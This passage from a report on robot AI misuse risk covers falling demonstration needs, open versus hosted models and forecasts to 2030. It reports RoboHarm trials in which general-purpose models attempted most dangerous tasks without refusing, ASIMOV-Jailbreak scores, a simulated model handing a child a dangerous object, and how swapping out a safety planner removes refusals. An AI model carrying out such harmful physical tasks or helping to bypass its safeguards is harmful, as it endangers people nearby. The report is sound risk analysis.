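Some companies also reduce the skill customers need by fine-tuning models for them. Dream Labs sells this service, and Google did it for the Berkeley group that tested On-Device on a humanoid. The company receives the demonstrations and can check what they show, so a misuser who relies on the service gives up some secrecy.

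### Short tasks and one-off success

Retraining a robot model to do a short, simple task already takes little data. GEN-1.5 averaged 83% success with about 50 demonstrations of each task, and the first Gemini Robotics model passed 70% success on seven of eight short tasks with at most 100. Both models are closed, but π0.5 is open, and the Berkeley group's copy succeeded at least half the time on two of three tasks with two hours of demonstrations per task.

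Developers would consider a 50% success rate poor because a factory needs a robot that rarely fails. Someone who wants to cause harm once may need only one success and may be able to try again after a failure, so N(50%) can be a better measure than N(99%) of how difficult harmful retraining is. If a failed attempt would alert people or use up the materials, the person would need a much more reliable robot.

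A person could also do most short, simple tasks by hand. A robot adds more danger when it works unattended, in several places at once, or far from whoever is responsible. In those situations, nobody is there to reset the scene after a mistake, and errors accumulate over a long job, so the robot needs the high success rates that take hundreds or thousands of demonstrations, or a lot of practice. The drop in required demonstrations has therefore lowered the barrier to harmful retraining most for short, simple tasks, where a robot adds the least to what a person can already do.

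### Dangerous tasks that need no retraining

If a robot can already perform a task from an instruction, the need for demonstrations offers no protection. The company Robocurve tested this in September 2026 with RoboHarm, a set of five dangerous tasks for a pair of robot arms. It gave each of three models every instruction 20 times. Nobody had retrained the models for these tasks or disguised the requests.

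Two of the models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, are general-purpose. They received camera images and moved the arms through tool calls, which are structured commands to other software. The third, MolmoAct2 from the research institute Ai2, is an action model that turns images and an instruction into movement.

| Results of 100 trials per model | Refused on safety grounds | Attempted the task | Completed it |
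|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20 | 80 | 34 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 97 | 60 |
| MolmoAct2 | 0 | 71 | 6 |

The 97% in the Tom's Hardware headline matches Astra's result alone. Across all three models, the figure is 83%.

All 20 of Fable's refusals were for the same instruction, the only one that named a violent act. Its scene was also the only one with a human-like figure, so the test can't show whether the words or the figure led the model to refuse. In the other four tasks, the danger came from the combination of objects, and Fable attempted all 80 trials.

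Astra completed 60% of the trials with no demonstrations of the tasks. Lack of skill stopped it far more often than refusal did, and that protection will weaken as robots improve. An overheated arm ended 25 of the 300 trials. Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions* notes that Robocurve used only one wording for each instruction, so a small change in phrasing might produce more or fewer refusals.

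Earlier research had found similar weaknesses in language models that could control robots. Researchers gave the models everyday roles, such as helping in a kitchen or assisting an older adult, and made requests that involved physical harm, abuse or unlawful behaviour. Lindahl (2025), writing for Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, reports that every model failed. The researchers called for independent safety certification, like that in aviation and medicine.

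One-shot models also make refusal harder. Skild S1 can take a video as its prompt instead of a written instruction, so a text-only filter would have nothing to check. The developer needs a model that can detect from a demonstration that the outcome would be harmful, even if each movement looks ordinary.

### Why planners refuse and action models mostly don't

In systems such as Gemini Robotics, most refusals come from the planning model. It has access to the user's request and the overall goal, and it can answer in words. DeepMind built its July 2026 planner, Gemini Robotics-ER 2, on the general-purpose model Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the planner's model card, reports that the planner and Gemini 3.5 Flash comply about equally well with Google's policies against harmful content.

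An action model usually gets much less context. It may receive only the next step, such as picking up a bottle, without being told what the bottle is for. The stage of π0.5 that moves the arms works this way. Digital Trends points out that MolmoAct2 also can't refuse in words. When it doesn't complete a dangerous task, an observer can't assume that it declined. It more likely lacked the skill, since it had completed none of 100 trials on another Robocurve test, with stationery.

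The planner and the action model can also be separated. Hansen and Xu (2026) write in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the planner can hand movements to any action model. A developer can therefore add a careful planner to an action model that has no safeguards, but anyone who controls the action model's weights can also choose a different planner or use none. The planner's refusals offer protection only while the operator chooses to keep that planner.

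A planner also has to understand what is happening around the robot. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models on six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always behaved well when the researchers described the situations in text, but when they controlled a simulated robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings and behaved much less safely. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, brought a small child a dangerous object in 30 of 100 simulations.

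Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to expose failures, so the 30% is not an estimate of how often this would happen in a home. The result does show that a model that has learned a rule can still break it because it fails to recognise the situation. A text-only test of harmful requests could therefore greatly overestimate how well a planner would refuse them when controlling a robot.

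To stop a harmful task partway through, the planner must also keep track of what the robot is doing. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 identified how far a task had progressed, to the nearest fifth, in 57.4% of cases. When locating a key event in a video, it was off by 0.96 seconds on average. That may be good enough to halt a slow household job, but less so if the harm happens in an instant.

### What the ASIMOV benchmarks measure

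Google DeepMind has published several robot safety tests under the name ASIMOV. In July 2026 it introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests the planner as a supervisor of the action model. Parada writes that it measures whether the planner refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain. Hansen and Xu write that it also tests whether the planner enforces safety constraints and monitors the surroundings. Neither announcement includes a score on the test.

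Much of ASIMOV-Agentic covers accidents and misunderstandings in which the user wants the robot to be safe. ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which DeepMind released in November with Gemini Robotics 2.5, is closer to deliberate misuse. A jailbreak is a request worded to get around a model's rules. Infobae describes the test as hundreds of prompts that disguise unsafe requests across dozens of scenes, and says DeepMind made it open source for other researchers to use.

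News reports give two sets of results, both attributed to DeepMind.

| Source of the figures | Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini Robotics-ER 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Infobae | 99.5% | 82% |
| UA.News, citing Ars Technica | 98.8% | 73.5% |

Argon is the general-purpose model that supervises the robot's decisions in the new system. Infobae calls its figures resistance to jailbreaks, while UA.News reports a safety rate and says the dataset has 1,500 prompts. The outlets may be reporting different subsets of the prompts or different ways of scoring the answers. Neither explains how DeepMind calculated its results, so there is no good reason to prefer one pair of figures or to average them.

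Both pairs of figures show a large improvement from ER 2 to Argon, but they differ in how many failures remain. If each pair applied to all 1,500 prompts, Argon would have failed on about 8 by Infobae's figure and 18 by the other. ER 2 would have failed on 270 or about 400, depending on the pair. Infobae adds that nobody outside the company has verified the results.

A small failure rate can still matter if someone keeps trying. If 100 different prompts each had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 39%. At 1.2% each, it would be 70%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that recognises one version of a request will probably recognise similar ones. A company that hosts the model can also notice repeated attempts and close the account.

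DeepMind's results suggest that better models will recognise harm better. RoboHarm is a reason not to expect this automatically, because Astra completed the most dangerous tasks and refused only two of them. ASIMOV-Jailbreak uses disguised requests, which general instructions about robot safety may help a model detect. Robocurve asked for dangerous tasks directly, and most of its instructions didn't mention harm. A model could therefore do well on ASIMOV-Jailbreak and still miss the danger in an ordinary sentence about ordinary objects.

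### Hosted, local and open-weight models

When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can screen requests, keep records and withdraw access. This is the best argument that needing fewer demonstrations won't lead directly to more misuse, but only some robot models run this way.

| Model | How people can use it | Can the developer screen each request? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2, a planner | Publicly, over the internet | Yes |
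| Gemini Robotics 2.5, an action model | Google's partners only, on cloud servers | Yes |
| Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 | Early-access partners, on the robot's own computer | Not when the robot is offline |
| Dream-1 | Paying customers, over the internet | Yes |
| Skild S1 | No public access at launch | Not applicable |
| π0.5 | Anyone can download the weights | No |

The table shows what each arrangement allows, but a developer that can screen requests may not do it well. Although On-Device 2 is a closed model, it can work without an internet connection, so DeepMind can't rely on checking each request later and has to choose its partners carefully. Parada says the model typically adapts to a new robot with fewer than 200 examples, so getting access to the model is a bigger barrier than recording the examples.

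Terms of use add some protection, mainly against careless customers. Google DeepMind's model card for ER 2 forbids safety-critical uses, including in healthcare and transport, where a malfunction could cause injury or death. Someone who intends harm would ignore such terms, but the terms give the company grounds to end that person's access.

Developers lose this control when they release a model's weights. Physical Intelligence published π0.5's weights, along with fine-tuning code under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, the model in the *RoboCasa365* experiments, is also available to download. Even if a licence forbids harmful use, the developer can't switch off a copy on someone else's computer.

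Fortunately, the open models that outsiders have tested are considerably weaker than the best closed ones. In the fairest comparison, the Berkeley group's copy of the closed Gemini Robotics On-Device did better than the open π0.5 on all three tasks after the same demonstrations, by the widest margin on the hardest task. The two models came out within about two months of each other in 2025, so age alone doesn't explain the gap. Open models also need more than a few examples in simulation, where GR00T N1.5 still failed most of its attempts at kitchen tasks after 50 demonstrations of each.

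Nobody has published a comparable test of open models against GEN-1.5 or S1, which have the strongest one-shot results and both appear to be closed. An open-weight model with the same abilities would let someone teach a robot a new short task from one recording, and no company could see the request. The need for demonstrations would then provide almost no protection on short tasks, and success would depend on the robot, the objects and the person's skill.

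General-purpose models may shift some of the risk back to hosted services. According to Bhamidipaty and colleagues, Astra has outperformed the best VLAs at manipulation, even though OpenAI didn't build it specifically for robots. If the most capable robot controllers are large hosted models, their developers will have more opportunity to refuse dangerous requests. RoboHarm shows that developers still have a lot of work to do on refusing them.

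### Precision, force and people who resist

The need to collect many demonstrations should remain a barrier for longer in tasks that require very precise movement. Under Xu and colleagues' precision law, the number of demonstrations needed rises steeply as the tolerance gets tighter, and beyond some point no number is enough. Engineers can achieve precision in other ways, but that takes skill that a ready-made robot model would otherwise make unnecessary.

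Force poses a similar difficulty, though it may get easier. *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force* describes research in which vision-language models use general knowledge to estimate an object's physical properties and choose how a robot should move. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) describes a dataset from China with 5,000 hours of manipulation, used to train a sense of touch that several types of robot can share. If that works well, each new task that depends on contact should need fewer demonstrations.

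Tasks involving people who move and resist are harder still. A bracket in a bin stays where it is until the robot touches it, but a person may step away, push back, call for help or switch the robot off. Each reaction may create a situation the demonstrations don't include, and the next reaction depends on what the robot does. The tests of GEN-1.5, S1 and π0.7 all involved inanimate objects, so they provide little evidence about how many demonstrations such a task would take.

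The robot's body and speed also limit the harm it can do. A pair of arms fixed to a table can reach only people who stay close to it. Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, and UA.News notes that this adds a delay before the robot responds. The delay matters more when a person is moving than when the robot is sorting parts. Faster computers on the robot would shorten the delay, but would also make it harder for a company to screen requests.

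Developers are already teaching robots to stop near people. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 halted a humanoid when someone came close and resumed only once the area was clear. Infobae reports that a new method for checking the robot's reasoning during a task raised safe completion by 43% when people were nearby. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* cautions that its detection of people is not a guaranteed safety-rated system. The detection is meant to prevent accidents, and it works only while the robot's operator leaves it in place.

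Training robots for useful work could also weaken this part of the barrier. A robot that helps patients out of bed has to cope with people who shift their weight, lose their balance or change their minds, and developers will need many recordings to teach it. A model trained on those recordings would handle contact with people much better than today's models. Someone who later retrained it toward harm might need far fewer recordings of their own.

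## How soon demonstration needs could approach zero

The data barrier will last only as long as new tasks require many demonstrations, so it matters how fast that number is falling. The table lists the main results since 2023 by date.

| Date | Model | What was new | Demonstrations used | Success | Who measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | RT-2 | Objects | 0 | 62–84% | Developer |
| March 2025 | Gemini Robotics | Short tasks | Up to 100 per task | Over 70% on 7 of 8 tasks | Developer |
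| April 2025 | π0.5 | Homes | 0 | About as good as training in those homes | Developer |
| Late 2025 | Model based on π0.6 | Hard household tasks | Under nine hours for most tasks | 52% | Developer |
| April 2026 | GEN-1 | Repetitive jobs | About an hour per job | 99% | Developer |
| April 2026 | π0.7 | Robot body, for a familiar task | 0 | 80% | Developer |
| 2026 | Gemini Robotics On-Device | Humanoid body and tasks | Two hours per task | 53–93% | Berkeley-led group |
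| August 2026 | GEN-1.5 | Short tasks | 1 | 59% | Developer |
| | | | About 50 per task | 83% | Developer |
| August 2026 | Skild S1 | Multi-step tasks | 1 | 66% per step | Developer |
| September 2026 | GE-Act 2.0 | Rooms and objects | 0 | 31–44% | Developer |
| October 2026 | Dream-1 | Two-armed robots | 0 | Average score of 59% | Developer |
| November 2026 | HumanWAM-Goal | 20 short tasks | 0, but with a picture of the result | 30.5% | Developer |
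| November 2026 | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | A factory job | A few weeks of training | 96% | Developer |

Developers ran every test except the one on the humanoid. Robots that had no demonstrations of the new task could usually draw on recordings of similar movements from other places or other robots. Both success rates above 95% came after extra training on the task itself.

The rows can't be joined into a trend line because the results aren't comparable. Skild AI counted steps, and a person repaired each failure so that the robot could continue. Dream-1's score may include partial credit. GEN-1 also used reinforcement learning, so its hour of recordings understates the training it needed to reach 99%.

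The closest to a like-for-like comparison is between the first Gemini Robotics model and GEN-1.5, which both learned short tasks. In 17 months, the number of demonstrations fell from up to 100 to about 50, while success stayed similar or rose. But each company chose its own tasks, and they were different.

### Extrapolating from Open-HumanWAM

The Open-HumanWAM study is a better basis for extrapolation because it varied the amount of human video while keeping the model and tasks the same. Ma and colleagues gave the copy trained without human video 50 demonstrations of each simulated task and measured its success with new backgrounds. The copy trained on 500 hours of video beat that result with 25 demonstrations but not with 10. The copy trained on 5,000 hours beat it with 5, the smallest number they tried.

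If the number of demonstrations follows a power law, then

N(H) = N(5,000) × (5,000 / H)^γ,

where H is the hours of video and γ is the base-10 logarithm of N(500) / N(5,000). The tests give only ranges for both numbers, so the answer depends on which values one picks.

| Demonstrations at 500 hours | Demonstrations at 5,000 hours | γ | Video at which one demonstration is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
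| 25 | 5 | 0.70 | 50,000 hours |
| 10 | 5 | 0.30 | About 1 million hours |
| 25 | 2 | 1.10 | About 9,400 hours |

In the top row, ten times as much video divides the number of demonstrations by five, so another tenfold increase takes it from five to one. In the middle row, each tenfold increase only halves the number, so going from five to one takes more than two tenfold increases. The bottom row is possible because the 5,000-hour copy might have needed fewer than five demonstrations.

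All three rows use a very low standard of success. The copy without video probably succeeded less than a quarter of the time with new backgrounds, so a model can count as needing only one demonstration here even if it fails most attempts.

The estimate changes greatly at a higher standard. The 500-hour copy reached 37.9% with 50 demonstrations, and the 5,000-hour copy exceeded that with 25. If the 5,000-hour copy needed all 25 to match 37.9%, the same calculation implies that a copy would need about 220 million hours to do so with one demonstration. If it needed only 20, the estimate is 9 million hours.

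Ma and colleagues trained a version on 50,000 hours of data, but they fine-tuned it on 50 or 100 demonstrations per task, so their results don't show whether one demonstration would be enough.

### Why the curve never reaches zero

Under a power law, the number of demonstrations needed falls with every tenfold increase in video but never reaches zero. A robot can manage without demonstrations only if its zero-shot success, S(0), reaches the required level, and the formula doesn't predict S(0). So although demonstrations come in whole numbers, a fitted value of 0.2 doesn't mean that the robot needs none.

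GE-Act 2.0 is the best source for such an estimate. On its better robot, zero-shot success rose from 17.1% to 44.1% as the final-stage data grew a hundredfold, so the odds of success roughly doubled with each tenfold increase. At that rate, 80% success would take about 8 million hours of data. Those were short tasks with familiar kinds of movement. A five-step job needs about 96% success per step to reach 80% overall, which would take billions of hours on the same curve. π0.7 did much better with far less data, so the curve doesn't show the best that other methods can do.

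Ma and colleagues write that a model pretrained only on human video can't control a robot directly and still needs demonstrations for every task. When they trained a model on human and robot data together, it could attempt tasks without demonstrations of them.

Open-HumanWAM's large reduction in demonstrations may not apply elsewhere, because it appeared mainly with new backgrounds and in model copies that learned 50 tasks together. Video of ordinary life also shows few examples of tasks that people rarely do.

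### A test with a million hours of video

Dyna Robotics (2026) announced Dyna-2 in August as the first robot model trained on more than a million hours of data, all of it first-person human video. gmagazine summarized the technical report. The company pretrained copies of the model on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million hours, then fine-tuned each on 14 tasks with at most 10 hours of robot data per task. The average score rose with the amount of pretraining data, from 20% to 28%, 45% and 53%.

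Ten hours would hold 600 one-minute demonstrations. So after a million hours of video, and possibly hundreds of demonstrations of some tasks, the robot scored only a little over half. Dyna Robotics didn't test the robot with only one demonstration of a task, and tasks such as tying rope may be harder than those in Open-HumanWAM. The result doesn't refute the middle row of the extrapolation, but it gives no reason to expect a million hours to be enough in general.

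The company says performance improves smoothly with more human data and hasn't hit a plateau. The average did keep rising, but the last tenfold increase in data added 8 points, compared with 17 for the previous one. The copy trained on a million hours was the best on only 9 of the 14 tasks.

Success on individual tasks did not rise smoothly. In topicqueue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, turning a key in a lockbox failed every time with up to 100,000 hours of video and succeeded 90% of the time with a million. This is only one task, but if others behave the same way, a smooth average will give little warning of when a particular task becomes possible.

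### How fast robot datasets are growing

Until recently, a million hours of data would have seemed absurd in robotics. AgiBot World, one of the larger public robot datasets, has about 3,000 hours. Generalist had 270,000 hours by November 2025 and was adding more than 10,000 a week. Five months later, its GEN-1 model had trained on more than 500,000 hours. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* used over 100,000 hours of data collected with handheld grippers.

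Collections of human video grew even faster. *DreamDojo* (February 2026) introduced 44,000 hours of video, the largest collection its researchers knew of for training world models. Six months later, Dyna-2 had more than twenty times as much.

More data has so far kept helping. In *EgoScale* (2026), the error in predicting people's hand movements fell by nearly the same amount each time the data doubled, up to about 20,000 hours, and real robots also improved. *HumanScale* (2026) found the same pattern on robot recordings, with no sign of levelling off by 5,000 hours. This trend can't continue forever, because the error would eventually become negative, but neither study reached the point where improvement slows.

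However, collecting data at a constant rate soon becomes too slow when each improvement takes ten times as much. At 10,000 hours a week, going from 500,000 hours to 5 million would take almost nine years. Generalist said its collection rate was accelerating.

Growth in useful data could slow for other reasons:

- Much of the available video is poor. Ma and colleagues' filtering kept only 45% of the hours they took from HumanNet, a collection of internet video.
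- New recordings increasingly repeat old ones. Another thousand hours of washing-up adds less than the first thousand did.
- Robot data remains expensive, and a model needs some of it to learn how its own motors respond.

This could also go faster, because robots can record themselves as they work and developers are finding uses for recordings they once threw away. *GE-Act 2.0* used robot recordings without instructions or success labels, which can include failed attempts, to train the part of its model that chooses movements.

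Plain video, which has no record of hand movements, may also be more useful than Open-HumanWAM suggested. Dyna Robotics added 50,000 hours of plain video to 50,000 hours with recorded hand movements, which cut the error on unfamiliar robot data by about two thirds. Plain video did little in Ma and colleagues' experiment, but their model had no recorded hand movements to learn from. Plain video may become useful only once a model has learned from enough recorded movement. Even then, the benefit shrinks, as adding 750,000 hours of plain video to 250,000 hours of recorded movement cut the error by only 16%.

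Better methods can also substitute for data. Putting hand movements into a consistent coordinate system gave the same gain as using about 3.7 times as much video, according to Ma and colleagues' scaling curve.

### Researchers who expect fast progress

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that his median estimate for when robots would run a household on their own was 2030. After the release of π0.7 in April 2026, he declined to guess when a system based on it might be ready for real use. However, BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can* quotes him as saying that the work was "progressing faster than I expected a couple of years ago".

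Generalist AI went further in August 2026, claiming that "past a certain threshold of pretraining, the cost of adaptation becomes negligible". It says every trend it has measured favours more pretraining and that it can't yet see where the improvement will level off.

The claim is fair for short tasks at 59% success, since a few seconds of recording is negligible. It doesn't hold at the success rates a business would want. According to Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026), the company said GEN-1 reached "production-level success rates", but this took an hour of robot data for each job plus reinforcement learning.

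Generalist AI compares GEN-1.5 with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 averaged about 45% on a range of language tasks after one example and about 65% after roughly a hundred. Within three years, its successors could follow most ordinary instructions with no examples, so the comparison suggests that robots might do the same before 2030. But language models gained this ability partly by training on answers that people wrote for that purpose, and a written answer is much cheaper to produce than a robot demonstration.

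### Goldberg and the data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Science Robotics* in August 2025 that robots face a "100,000-year data gap". A person would take roughly 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. He recommended first using conventional engineering to make robots useful, so they could collect data while they worked.

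Three months later, Generalist's announcement of GEN-0 included the heading "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". The announcement didn't name Goldberg, and the numbers don't support so strong a claim. If Goldberg meant reading around the clock, his 100,000 years is about 880 million hours, and even Dyna-2's million hours would be only about a thousandth of that.

The gap is large but could close within about five years. Generalist's collection nearly doubled in five months. If the largest collection kept doubling every five or six months from a million hours, it would pass 880 million in late 2030 or 2031. About 440,000 people would have to film themselves for a full working year to record that much. At an assumed $10 an hour, this would cost nearly $9 billion, which is a lot for a start-up but affordable for the largest technology companies.

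Robots also probably don't need as many hours of data as language models need of text. π0.5 learned to tidy unfamiliar homes with only 400 hours of data from mobile robots, although it had plenty of other data as well. What the missing hours would contain matters more than how many are missing. If they are mostly tasks that nobody has recorded, robots will still need demonstrations of those tasks, however many hours of other data they have.

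### Brooks and dexterity

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot vacuum company iRobot, argued in his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that more video won't give humanoids human-like dexterity, because human hands rely on thousands of touch sensors and video doesn't record touch. In January 2026 he predicted that deployed robots would remain far less dexterous than human hands beyond 2036.

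Later results are mixed. Physical Intelligence's robots used a key and turned a sock inside out without a sense of touch, and Dyna-2 learned its lockbox task, so robots can evidently do some tasks that seem to need touch by watching closely and trying again. But Physical Intelligence used hours of recordings for each task, and its robots had simple grippers, while Brooks was writing about humanoid hands.

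Dyna Robotics' bottle-cap task is a better test because it used two multi-fingered hands. After about 10 minutes of robot demonstrations, the version of the model trained on 1,000 hours of human video scored 10%, and the version trained on a million hours scored 50%. So more human video did help with finger control, though the robot was still unreliable.

*EgoStudy* (2026) supports Brooks more directly. Adding human video improved predictions of wrist movements more than predictions of finger movements. If this holds on real robots, tasks that depend on positioning the hand will need fewer demonstrations well before tasks that depend on finger movements. Brooks seems too confident about his date, given how quickly results have changed in a year, but he has a good reason to expect fine finger work to come late.

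### A forecast for three kinds of task

Demonstration needs will approach zero at different times for different tasks, so it makes sense to forecast three thresholds separately. For each threshold, people outside the developer choose the tasks after training has finished.

- For short tasks, such as opening a jar or closing a zip, the robot averages at least 80% success with one demonstration of each task or none.
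- For new household jobs of five or more steps, it completes at least 80% of attempts from an instruction alone, with no coach and no close match in its training data.
- For precise tasks, such as fitting a part with about a millimetre to spare, it succeeds 99% of the time with no demonstrations, practice or simulation of that task.

The probabilities are this report's own. They are judgements based on the evidence above, and no formula produced them.

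| Threshold | Closed models, by end of 2028 | Closed models, by end of 2030 | Open-weight models, by end of 2028 | Open-weight models, by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 85% | 95% | 65% | 90% |
| New household jobs | 40% | 70% | 20% | 55% |
| Precise tasks | 5% | 20% | 2% | 10% |

GEN-1.5 already scores 59% on short tasks with one demonstration. Its score would probably be lower on tasks that outsiders chose, but two more years of dataset growth should make up the difference.

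Open-weight models are further from working without demonstrations. Ma and colleagues tested several on a simulated robot that was new to HumanWAM-Goal, with no demonstrations. π0.5 succeeded 1.06% of the time and π0 0.12%, while HumanWAM-Goal, which also received a picture of the finished task, reached 13.94%. But the group has published its model, its code and 50,000 hours of data, which others can build on. The biggest uncertainty is whether companies with the best models will keep releasing weights.

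Once an open-weight model passes the threshold for short tasks, the need to record demonstrations will no longer seriously hinder someone retraining a robot for a short harmful task, though they will still need a robot and the skill to set it up. The developer of a hosted model could still refuse such use.

New household jobs are harder to forecast. π0.7 failed at them when given a single instruction but succeeded with a coach, so a large part of its difficulty was not knowing what to do next. General-purpose models are improving quickly at that kind of planning. Carrying out the movements is the bigger problem. Even with a demonstration, Skild S1 succeeded at only 66% of steps, while a five-step job requires 96% per step. A robot that notices its mistakes and tries again could succeed with a lower rate, which is the main reason this report puts the chance for closed models at 40% by 2028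 instead of much lower.

This threshold matters most for the data barrier. A robot that passes it can do long unattended jobs without retraining, and those are the jobs where it adds most to what a person could do by hand. Preventing harm would then depend on the model refusing harmful requests, which offers little protection once the weights are public.

Robots will probably still need training data for each precise task after 2030. GEN-1 reached 99% success only with training on each job, and Xu and colleagues found that the number of demonstrations needed rises steeply as tolerances tighten. A robot could reach 99% sooner by practising alone or in a simulation built by another model. That wouldn't meet the threshold, but it would still make retraining easier because no person would have to record demonstrations. Someone who needs only one success could also use a less reliable robot.

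None of the three thresholds covers tasks in which a person moves away or resists. Developers have published too few results on such tasks to support a forecast.
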